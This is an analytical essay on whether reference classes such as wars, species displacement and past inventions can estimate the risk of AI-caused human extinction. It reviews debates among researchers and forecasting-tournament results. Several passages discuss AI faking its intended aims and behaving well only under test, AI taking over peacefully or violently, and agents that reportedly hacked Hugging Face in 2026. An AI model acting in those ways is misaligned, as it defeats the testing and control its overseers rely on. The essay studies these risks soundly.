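Grilo's estimates for war are some of the lowest in the casualty class, but he thinks another class suits AI better. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a reader asked whether the same method could show that AI won't kill everyone. The argument would be that AI is a machine, and machines kill only a tiny share of humanity each year, through car crashes and factory accidents. The reader suspected this was a mistake, because it would put advanced AI in the same category as cars and construction machinery.

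Grilo agreed. He replied that the best reference class for extinction by AI is "how species have gone extinct in the past", and that advanced AI is much more like a new species than a car is. He cited Steinhardt's conditions for extinction by a newcomer, and said that the greatest risk seemed to be natural selection favouring AIs over humans. (He added that this wouldn't necessarily be bad, but that is a judgement about what would be valuable afterwards and doesn't change the probability.)

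His reply fits his view that it makes no sense to put the risk from AI as low as his figure for war. The species record can support low estimates as well as high ones, so his reply does not commit him to a high one. But someone can accept all his statistics on war and still think AI is far more dangerous than war.

In the same comment, Grilo says that deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks are still a strong reason to think humans won't go extinct through "an AI war or terrorist attack". Whether he is right depends on who is fighting. If two governments used AI weapons against each other, both would still want their own people to survive, so the history of war would be relevant, although new weapons might make it a poor guide to the death toll. If an AI fought people for its own purposes, it might have no population to protect and no use for a surrender, and the casualty record contains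 no war against such an enemy.

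## Does being built by people set AI apart from a rival species?

AI differs from a rival species because people build it, and most of the resulting differences are reassuring. People choose what to train it for, supply its electricity and chips, and can prepare before it becomes more capable than they are. No animal had these advantages when modern humans arrived. But these advantages are weakest against the kind of AI the species comparison is about, which is far more capable than people and has aims its developers didn't intend.

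### Training and domestication

AI developers try to give their systems particular aims, whereas Neanderthals had no influence over what modern humans wanted. Developers do this through training, in which software repeatedly adjusts a system's internal settings until its behaviour matches examples or earns high scores. People similarly turned wolves into dogs by breeding the animals whose behaviour they liked. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* ends with this comparison, which is more hopeful because people and dogs both benefit from their partnership.

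Dog breeders could judge a puppy's temperament fairly well from its behaviour because the puppy didn't know they were deciding whether to breed from it. AI developers may lose this advantage, since an AI more capable than they are might recognise a test and behave well only until it was over.

Training may not need to be perfect, though. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people's values differ too. If an AI's values were as close to yours as other people's are, its influence over the future might be no worse for you than theirs. She thinks training could get that close, because AI already learns other complicated things well. For example, programs that learn from photographs of faces almost never draw one without a nose. She adds that developers don't have to give AI long-term aims. Someone who cares most about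 winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time accumulating money and power.

Human values are harder to check than faces because, as a reader of Grace's article replied, developers have to infer them from people's behaviour, which includes mistakes and accidents. Grace mentions the more serious problem that a system might understand its situation and pretend to have the aims its developers want, in which case its real aims could be almost anything.

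Suppose developers train 1,000 systems, of which 900 acquire the intended aims and 100 acquire other aims and hide them. All 1,000 behave well, so there is a 10% chance that any given system is pretending. If a test exposes half of the pretenders, the chance for a system that passes is 50 in 950, or about 5%. But if the pretenders can recognise every test, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the systems pass.

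Matthew Barnett, who disputes many of the usual arguments about AI risk, is more optimistic. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* (2024), he argued that the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 was significant evidence that training works. He accepted that the model might be lying about its motives, or might understand morality without caring about it, but he thought it more likely that the good behaviour it had learned carried over to new situations, as a person's would. He didn't claim this proved that smarter-than-human AI would be easy to train.

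However, training did not stop AI agents from hacking Hugging Face in 2026. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, whereas agents carry out long tasks in which breaking a rule may help them succeed. A system's good answers about ethics may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act during a difficult task.

Barnett argued in the comments on another of his posts, *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), that AI should have values closer to ours than aliens would, because it learns from human data. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he was considering only AI that had taken over, and that a takeover would be strong evidence that training had failed. Barnett doubted this. He also said that evolution and upbringing give people similar reasons to deceive each other, and that he expected developers to catch the worst cases.

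Greenblatt's reply suggests a way to combine the prospects for training with the species record. If we leave aside people who build dangerous AI on purpose, then

chance of extinction = chance that training fails × chance of extinction if it fails

The species record is evidence only about the chance of extinction if training fails, because no animal ever trained the humans it met. If a forecaster sets that chance at 50%, based on the share of large mammal species lost, and gives training a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the overall chance of extinction is 5%. If ten developers each ran an independent 10% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 65%, although the systems that worked properly might help people contain any that didn't.

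### Dependence on people

In a 2023 Noema essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the species comparison. They argue that one species drives another extinct in three ways: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing the climate or its habitat. None of these applies to AI "as it stands", they say, because people supply its resources, it can't physically hunt us, and people control its effect on the climate.

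Richards and colleagues' account of extinction leaves out disease, which played a part in some of the bird extinctions linked to introduced species. They also say they know of no species except humans that wiped out a less intelligent one. Cats are a likely counterexample, though people carried them to most of the places where they contributed to extinctions.

To show that intelligence isn't decisive, the essay describes how plants spread and diversified in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago. By changing the atmosphere, they may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three quarters of all species. This is a good objection to the idea that the smarter species always wins, but it isn't reassuring about AI, because plants with no intelligence may have wiped out animals they neither hunted nor competed with.

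A published reply to the essay accepts that intelligence rarely decides which species survive, but argues that humans are an exception because their advantage is so large. It compares humans with other newcomers that had an unusual advantage, such as the cane toad, whose poison killed many predators that weren't used to it. The reply doesn't name any species that the toads wiped out, so humans remain its only clear example of a species whose intelligence drove others extinct.

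The essay is more persuasive when it argues that AI would depend on people. Before AI could do without them, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and internet cables, including all the repairs. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robots are improving much more slowly than software. Until then, they argue, a superintelligent AI would try to preserve humanity because it would recognise that it needs people, much as people need plants for oxygen.

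This kind of dependence lasts until machines can do every essential job. If AI needs 100 kinds of work to keep running and machines can do 99 of them, it still depends on the people who do the last one. AI could therefore need much less human help with its own research and still depend on people for physical work such as repairing power lines. But if AI systems did most research themselves, they might speed up progress in robotics, and fewer people would follow the work closely enough to notice a problem.

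AI's dependence on people might also protect only some of them. We need plants for oxygen, yet we still clear forests. If AI needed 100 million workers to run its power stations, mines and factories, and another 400 million people to feed, teach and care for those workers, it could still operate without the other 7.5 billion, about 94% of humanity. Dependence therefore protects people better against extinction than against a population collapse.

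An AI's dependence on people offers no protection if the AI doesn't recognise it or doesn't aim to survive. Some germs, for example, kill the hosts they need. Richards and colleagues themselves think a flawed and not very intelligent AI is more likely than a superintelligent one to cause mass deaths by accident, such as when a military lets it launch nuclear weapons.

### Trade, law and revived Neanderthals

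Even an AI that could live without people might prefer to trade with them. In December 2023, Barnett posted a thought experiment that reverses the usual comparison with Neanderthals. Suppose people brought Neanderthals back, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and let them live among us until there were enough of them to defeat everyone else. Barnett would still doubt that they were likely to wipe us out in the near future, even if their values differed from ours. He thinks anyone who predicts extinction, whether by these Neanderthals or by AI, should explain specifically why it would happen.

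Greenblatt replied that the comment Barnett was answering was about taking over the world, and that he thought extinction was unlikely even after a takeover. Barnett pointed out that the discussion had begun with a request for accounts of how AI could cause extinction. So they largely agreed about extinction, but Greenblatt was more worried about who would be in control.

The thought experiment makes coexistence look easier than it might be with AI. Barnett allows the revived Neanderthals to have different values from ours, but they would still have almost the same needs. They would need breathable air, farmland and a mild climate, so they would have their own reasons to preserve what keeps us alive. They could also have children with us, as the original Neanderthals did.

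Barnett gave a fuller argument in July 2024, in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its work and buy an enormous number of them legally. A violent takeover would take a lot of resources and might fail, and other AIs would have reasons to resist it. He expects any future war to be between mixed alliances of people and AIs, not between people and AIs as opposing sides.

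Erich Grunewald replied that the same considerations applied to the original Neanderthals. Fighting them meant losses, they had good reason to fight back, and modern humans were not united either, yet the Neanderthals disappeared. Barnett answered that this shows a less intelligent population sometimes dies out beside a more intelligent one, not that it does so by default.

Barnett is right that one case can't establish a default. But the Neanderthals pose another problem for his argument, because a very small rise in their death rate could have ended them without a war. The losses that deter violence don't prevent a newcomer from slowly taking over land and food.

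Comparative advantage is a well-known economic reason to think that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while Tom can write one report or cook one meal. The robot could write five reports in the time it takes to cook one meal. If Tom trades it a meal for three reports, the robot saves two reports' worth of time, and Tom gets three reports for an hour's work instead of one.

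This doesn't guarantee that Tom can make a living. Suppose he earns $20 a day from trade and spends $10 a day on food. Then AI companies buy farmland for data centres and power stations, and the price of his food rises to $30. Tom is still better off trading than not trading, but he can't afford to eat. He would be safer if he owned some of the land, since he could grow food on it or charge the companies rent. For people much less productive than AI, secure property may matter more than the chance to work.

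Property rights are secure only if someone enforces them. Barnett observes that almost nobody fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't taken away his power. But most other people are about as powerful as he is and rely on the same laws. AIs might uphold human property rights because they want stable rules among themselves, but they might also agree on rules that leave people out. European settlers traded and signed treaties with Indigenous Americans, then took most of their land.

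Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the discussion, worried about a takeover in which AIs break no laws. They might gain control peacefully, decide that people use too many resources, and reduce people's rights and then their numbers, until a small population remained in something like a nature reserve. Barnett thinks a peaceful takeover would be much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself. That view is partly a judgement about whether AIs' interests matter as much as ours, and it doesn't affect how likely people are to survive.

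Grace suggests a different kind of legal protection. People get most of their power from their place in society, and an AI without property, wages, votes or trust would find it hard to gain much. Its owners would keep any money it earned. But Barnett's argument relies on AI having a lawful way to get what it wants. Denying AI that option would give it less to lose by breaking the law, while granting it could let AI gradually buy up the resources people live on.

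### Time to adapt

Unlike mammoths, which had no warning of human hunters, people have known for years that more capable AI might arrive. Extinctions were less severe in Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans, which suggests that time to adapt may matter. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* concludes that people can likewise learn to reduce the risks as AI develops.

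People can adapt to AI through laws, habits and technology, which change much faster than genes. Evolution won't help, since AI research has existed for only about three human generations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will have decades to adapt, because organisations are slow to make use of new technologies. Electricity barely raised factory productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

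Barnett thinks AI could plausibly change the world much faster than that, though he is less worried about the outcome than many people who study the risk.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| African animals evolving alongside the genus *Homo* | about 2 million years |
| Extinctions increasing after people reached Australia | a few thousand years |
| Factories learning to benefit from electricity | about 40 years |
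| Developers making self-driving cars safe enough to use | more than 20 years |
| AI transforming the world, in Barnett's fast scenario | several months to a few years |

A group's safety depends on how quickly it adapts compared with how quickly the danger grows. A species that needs 20,000 years to evolve a fear of hunters who can wipe it out in 1,000 adapts 20 times too slowly. Governments are five times too slow if they need five years to pass and enforce a law and AI goes from useful to uncontrollable in one year.

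People can make up for being slow by starting early. Barnett considers it extremely likely that people will take measures against an AI catastrophe, and any such measures make humanity safer than species that could do nothing until the hunters arrived. Richards and colleagues list developments that should prompt action, including automated supply chains and autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction. These would be easy to see, but someone would also have to stop them, even though a company that automates a mine will usually make money and a government may fear that its rivals will build the weapons first.

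People can even delay the arrival of AI, which no animal could do with a rival species, but they disagree about how long to wait. Greenblatt suggested that people who care most about the distant future should delay AI until another year of waiting would lower the chance of doom by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. Barnett would stop waiting sooner, partly because he gives more weight to people alive today, many of whom might die before they could benefit from AI.

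Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also cover only technologies that spread when people adopt them. An office may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them.

### One invention among many

*AI as Normal Technology* also opposes treating AI as "a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. If they are right, the natural reference class is earlier inventions, none of which has ended humanity.

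*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities, and decline to predict what would come after the advanced AI they discuss. Someone who thought AI had a 90% chance of being a normal technology and a 10% chance of behaving like a rival species could agree with them about the median and still be very worried.

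Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people will keep up with AI by using it. Humans became powerful through tools and knowledge, and they see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people working with AI. This differs from the species record, since mammoths couldn't use the hunters' weapons. But they admit that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. They expect few important tasks to be like chess. If they are wrong, people who kept a role in decisions would mostly be approving AI's choices without being able to improve them.

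The usual objection to counting AI among inventions is that earlier inventions had no goals. A dynamo, for example, doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off. Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class therefore fits AI used as a tool much better than an AI agent with its own goals.

Grace's example of an invention that pursues goals is the corporation. She takes the standard argument that AI will destroy humanity and replaces "AI" with "corporation". Corporations seek revenue and power, their goals differ from most people's, and they can do things that no individual could. The argument therefore seems to imply that they will destroy us, yet the problems they cause have so far been manageable. Grace concludes that anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than corporations needs to explain which difference makes it so.

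The most important difference is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order or report it to the police, and a plan that killed everyone would kill the directors and shareholders too. A company that replaced its staff and managers with AI would lose those safeguards. Corporations are therefore a good precedent for AI that works under human managers and alongside human colleagues, but a poor one for AI that works only with other AI.

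## Can reference classes settle the matter?

Reference classes can't settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They can inform an estimate of what would happen if an AI far more capable than people escaped human control, but they help little in judging whether such an escape will happen. Forecasters need other evidence for that, and how strong that evidence must be depends heavily on which class they started from.

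### Does any class fit?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to give a probability. A forecast from past cases is accurate only if similar processes produce those cases and the new one. Coin tosses meet this condition almost perfectly. Car accidents meet it fairly well, so an insurer's estimate might change by 20% if it were based on a different set of drivers. Political events such as a Greek exit from the euro meet it less well, and extinction by AI meets it even less well than those.

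People have offered animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties.

No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as they become larger. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The future of AI, by contrast, depends on technical progress and government decisions, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

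Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, without similar cases or a reliable theory, a probability of extinction by AI is a guess. They object to governments restricting AI on the basis of such guesses, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. They don't mind people making the guesses or drawing general lessons from past disasters.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. They answer a similar point by putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That principle is about who has to justify a policy, and it doesn't lower the risk.

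### Arrival and outcome

A camper can learn from hospital records how often viper bites kill people, but not whether there are vipers near her tent. The species record has the same limitation, which becomes clear if we split the estimate in two:

P(extinction) = P(such an AI arrives) × P(extinction given that it arrives)

Here "such an AI" means an AI far more capable than people and outside their control. Both uncertainties that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise therefore belong to the first factor. The table's chances of arrival within 50 years are invented. The 50% is the share of large mammal species that died out, and the 0.5% is close to Freitas-Groff's figures for introduced mammals.

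| Chance that such an AI arrives | Chance of extinction if it does | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Two forecasters who both rely on large mammals could reach estimates of 1% and 30% because they disagree about the chance of arrival, and studying large-mammal extinctions further would not narrow that gap. The species record does bear on disagreements about which newcomers AI resembles, which could lead two forecasters who agree on a 60% chance of arrival to estimates of 0.3% and 30%.

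Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that animal extinctions can't produce a complete forecast, but they go too far if they mean that the extinctions are no help. The species record may still be a poor guide to the second factor, because people, unlike mammoths, can organise against a threat. A forecaster can respond to this separate objection by adjusting the 50%.

### Guessing with numbers

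A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, wrote a reply defending probabilities for events that have no clear reference class. People who avoid numbers still make predictions, using phrases such as "very unlikely" that mean different things to different readers. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, before the invasion on 24 February and while news outlets were still publishing contradictory predictions.

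The reply also argues that policymakers can learn more from the reasons behind a forecast than from the exact figure. For example, if a forecaster says an AI-enabled cyberattack would make them much more worried, others can watch for that warning sign.

These are good reasons to state a probability, but not to believe it, because a number can make a guess about AI clearer without making it more accurate. The Ukraine forecast was useful because users had relevant news to react to and found out within weeks whether they were right, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way.

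### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky objects to people using the outside view to end discussions. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he accepts that it works well for ordinary tasks. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students correctly answered one day before. They would have forecast better by relying on that experience and ignoring their current plans.

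Yudkowsky compares using students' past essays to make predictions about a new one to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The past essays resembled the new one as closely as they resembled each other. He doesn't think the method's success with essays justifies using it to dismiss arguments about self-improving AI, which has no such set of earlier cases.

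He illustrates the problem with three predictions:

- The economist Robin Hanson grouped the next great change with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each began a period of faster growth, so he predicted an economy that doubles every week or two.
- A commenter called taw grouped belief in such a change with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly always been wrong.
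- Yudkowsky himself would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He would infer that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look far too cautious.

Whichever prediction came true, its supporters could say afterwards that they had chosen the right class. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute over which class to use "reference class tennis". He would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes a further dispute, over whether a particular example belongs in a class. This can matter a lot. For example, the share of extinct human species that modern humans wiped out could be 1 in 18 or much higher, depending on which species we count.

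Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and wasn't trying to end the discussion. He suggested that each side examine how reliable its main concepts have been when other people used them, which is a useful test for both classes. "More capable newcomer" has a mixed record of predicting extinction, because it works for humans arriving among large mammals but fails for most introduced species. Grilo's curves have no record for events that kill most of humanity.

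Freitas-Groff answers Yudkowsky that forecasters should start with a reference class and then adjust for other arguments. He also thinks reference classes can test those arguments. If intelligence leads any agent to protect itself and gather resources, as some people predict for AI, we should see the same tendency in intelligent animals. He adds that even in "reference class tennis", where each side argues from a different class, the spread of results still shows what range is reasonable.

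His first reply deals with people who use a base rate to dismiss every other argument. But his second leaves the reference class problem unsolved, because people must still judge which events are similar, as *Multitudinous outside views* points out.

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which Kahneman deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford on how to choose a reference class, and guessed that Flyvbjerg would recommend trying several. If the statistics mostly agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". For extinction by AI, the statistics range from zero to 67% over 50 years, so a forecaster who follows this advice should think further instead of picking one class.

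### How much evidence each prior demands

Starting points matter less when the evidence is strong enough to overwhelm them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how strong it has to be. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Ana, the driver with a 5% prior, starts with odds of 5 to 95. If drivers who go on to crash are three times as likely as other drivers to have two speeding tickets, Ana's two tickets raise her odds to 15 to 95, or about 14%.

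The table applies the rule to estimates from both classes. The priors come from Grilo and Freitas-Groff, but neither reports the evidence needed, which is calculated here from their figures. "For" means evidence that is more likely if AI will cause extinction within 50 years, and "against" means evidence that is more likely if it won't.

| Starting point | Prior over 50 years | Evidence needed to reach 1% | Evidence needed to reach 10% |
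|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, median of 100 curves | about 3 in a trillion | 3 billion times likelier, for | 35 billion times, for |
| Wars, power law | 0.6% | 1.7 times, for | 18 times, for |
| Species, geometric mean | 0.52% | 1.9 times, for | 21 times, for |
| Species, arithmetic mean | 6.69% | 7 times, against | 1.5 times, for |
| Large mammal species | 50% | 99 times, against | 9 times, against |

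Someone who starts from the median curve for wars needs overwhelming evidence of danger before accepting a 1% risk, while someone who starts from the arithmetic mean for species needs evidence of safety to come down to 1%. These two people could agree on every argument about AI and still reach very different estimates of the risk.

Arguments about future technology are never as strong as the evidence the first row requires. Suppose you suspect that a coin has two heads. Each toss that lands heads is twice as likely if you are right as it would be with a fair coin, so you would need about 32 heads in a row to reach the required factor of 3 billion.

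Most of this burden comes from trusting the median curve completely. A forecaster who gave the power law even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right would have a prior of about 0.0006%. Raising that to 1% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,700, which is still high but nearly 2 million times lower than the median curve alone requires.

Clare objected to Grilo's tiny prior on similar grounds, citing Carlsmith's discussion of how very low probabilities limit later changes of mind. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, so someone who starts at 3 in a trillion can have at most about a 1 in 3 billion chance of ever reaching 1%. Clare pointed to the war in Ukraine, more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and military interest in AI, and didn't believe that such a world would destroy itself only once in 15 trillion years.

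This rule is easy to break by accident. The Metaculus manager imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at about one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise that estimate to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the sceptic's current estimate should be at least ten times higher.

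Grilo answered that Carlsmith's constraint applies to best guesses, while his own figure is a prior for war that isn't meant to be one. He saw some merit in using it as a starting point but didn't think people had to update from it formally. He also distrusted the feeling that the number is too small. He argued that people tend to give events they don't understand a probability between 1% and 99%, and that they had no evolutionary reason to distinguish 1 in 100 trillion from 1 in 10,000.

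This answers the charge of overconfidence, but it also weakens Grilo's claim that only extraordinary evidence could justify a high estimate of the extinction risk from a conflict involving AI. The evidence has to be extraordinary only if the tiny prior is a reasonable starting point, and Grilo doesn't fully commit to that.

### What forecasters did

Forecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction by AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, but estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the top quarter gave at least 1% and the bottom quarter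 gave almost zero.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed that the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed where they had good past data. From the historical rate of severe natural plagues, he estimates about a 20% chance of another before 2100. Experts said 8% and superforecasters said 4%, and he considers both reasonable given modern medicine. The groups disagreed much more about events that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and catastrophes caused by AI.

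Forecasters worked in teams, which wrote summaries of their arguments. The two reference classes compared here appear in these summaries less often than one might expect. Wars and pathogens come up mainly as ways AI might kill people, not as a source of base rates. One team called extinction very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but did not specify the rate in that passage. Sceptics more often argued that people are hard to wipe out because some live in deserts, on remote islands or in isolated tribes. They also cited failed predictions about AI. According to a participant whom Alexander quotes, they also cited technologies, such as the internet, that affected economic growth less than predicted.

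Some forecasters compared people to other species, but not always to predict extinction. One team wrote that an AI would have no reason to exterminate every raccoon, since they pose little threat to it, and that the same might be true of people in remote places. Another imagined AIs that saw humans as ants, a nuisance they could easily deal with. The comparison can therefore support either side, depending on the species chosen.

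In a later survey, the tournament's participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070, which roughly separates the danger of AGI from the chance that it arrives. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Doubts about whether AGI would arrive therefore explain part of the superforecasters' low estimates, but most superforecasters still thought humanity would probably survive it. The AGI in the survey only had to replace human labour cheaply, so it may have been much less capable than the AI in the species comparison.

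### The follow-up

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results of the institute's follow-up debate. The 22 participants were 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading and debating, and the median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. They forecast the probability of existential catastrophe, defined here as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

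The concerned participants began with the displacement class, citing the loss of large mammals on most continents. The sceptics leaned towards the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. That assumption is much broader than the record of wars and plagues, so the study doesn't directly compare the casualty class with the displacement class.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If catastrophe can happen only after such AI arrives, dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its figure for AI's arrival gives the chance of catastrophe after that point as roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. On this definition of powerful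 AI, the groups disagree almost entirely about what happens after it arrives.

The two groups' forecasts differ widely under a stronger definition of arrival. Both were asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. A sceptic could therefore accept the species record completely and still give a low risk for this century, because they would not expect AI to have that much power until centuries later.

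The two groups were closer when asked about a longer period, the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy. Extinction is only one of these outcomes, so the similar totals don't mean that the groups agreed on how likely it is.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that might reduce the disagreement. The best candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. If so, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. If not, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to about 23%. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to remove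 only about 5% of the disagreement. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant but doesn't answer the question by itself, because evaluators would have to conclude that AI had all three abilities.

### Can track records decide?

We could trust whichever group has predicted better in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust the tournament's forecasts at all, we should prefer those of the superforecasters, because earlier research found that superforecasters outperform subject experts. But some early results counted against the superforecasters. Alexander noted in 2023 that they had expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while a leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million.

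By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including AI progress, renewable energy and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. This is some reason not to dismiss the experts' higher estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't show that those estimates are right.

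Even a much longer record might not help, because ordinary questions are a poor test of skill with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would estimate a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. But on everyday questions the two would almost always give the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that being 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score higher would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.
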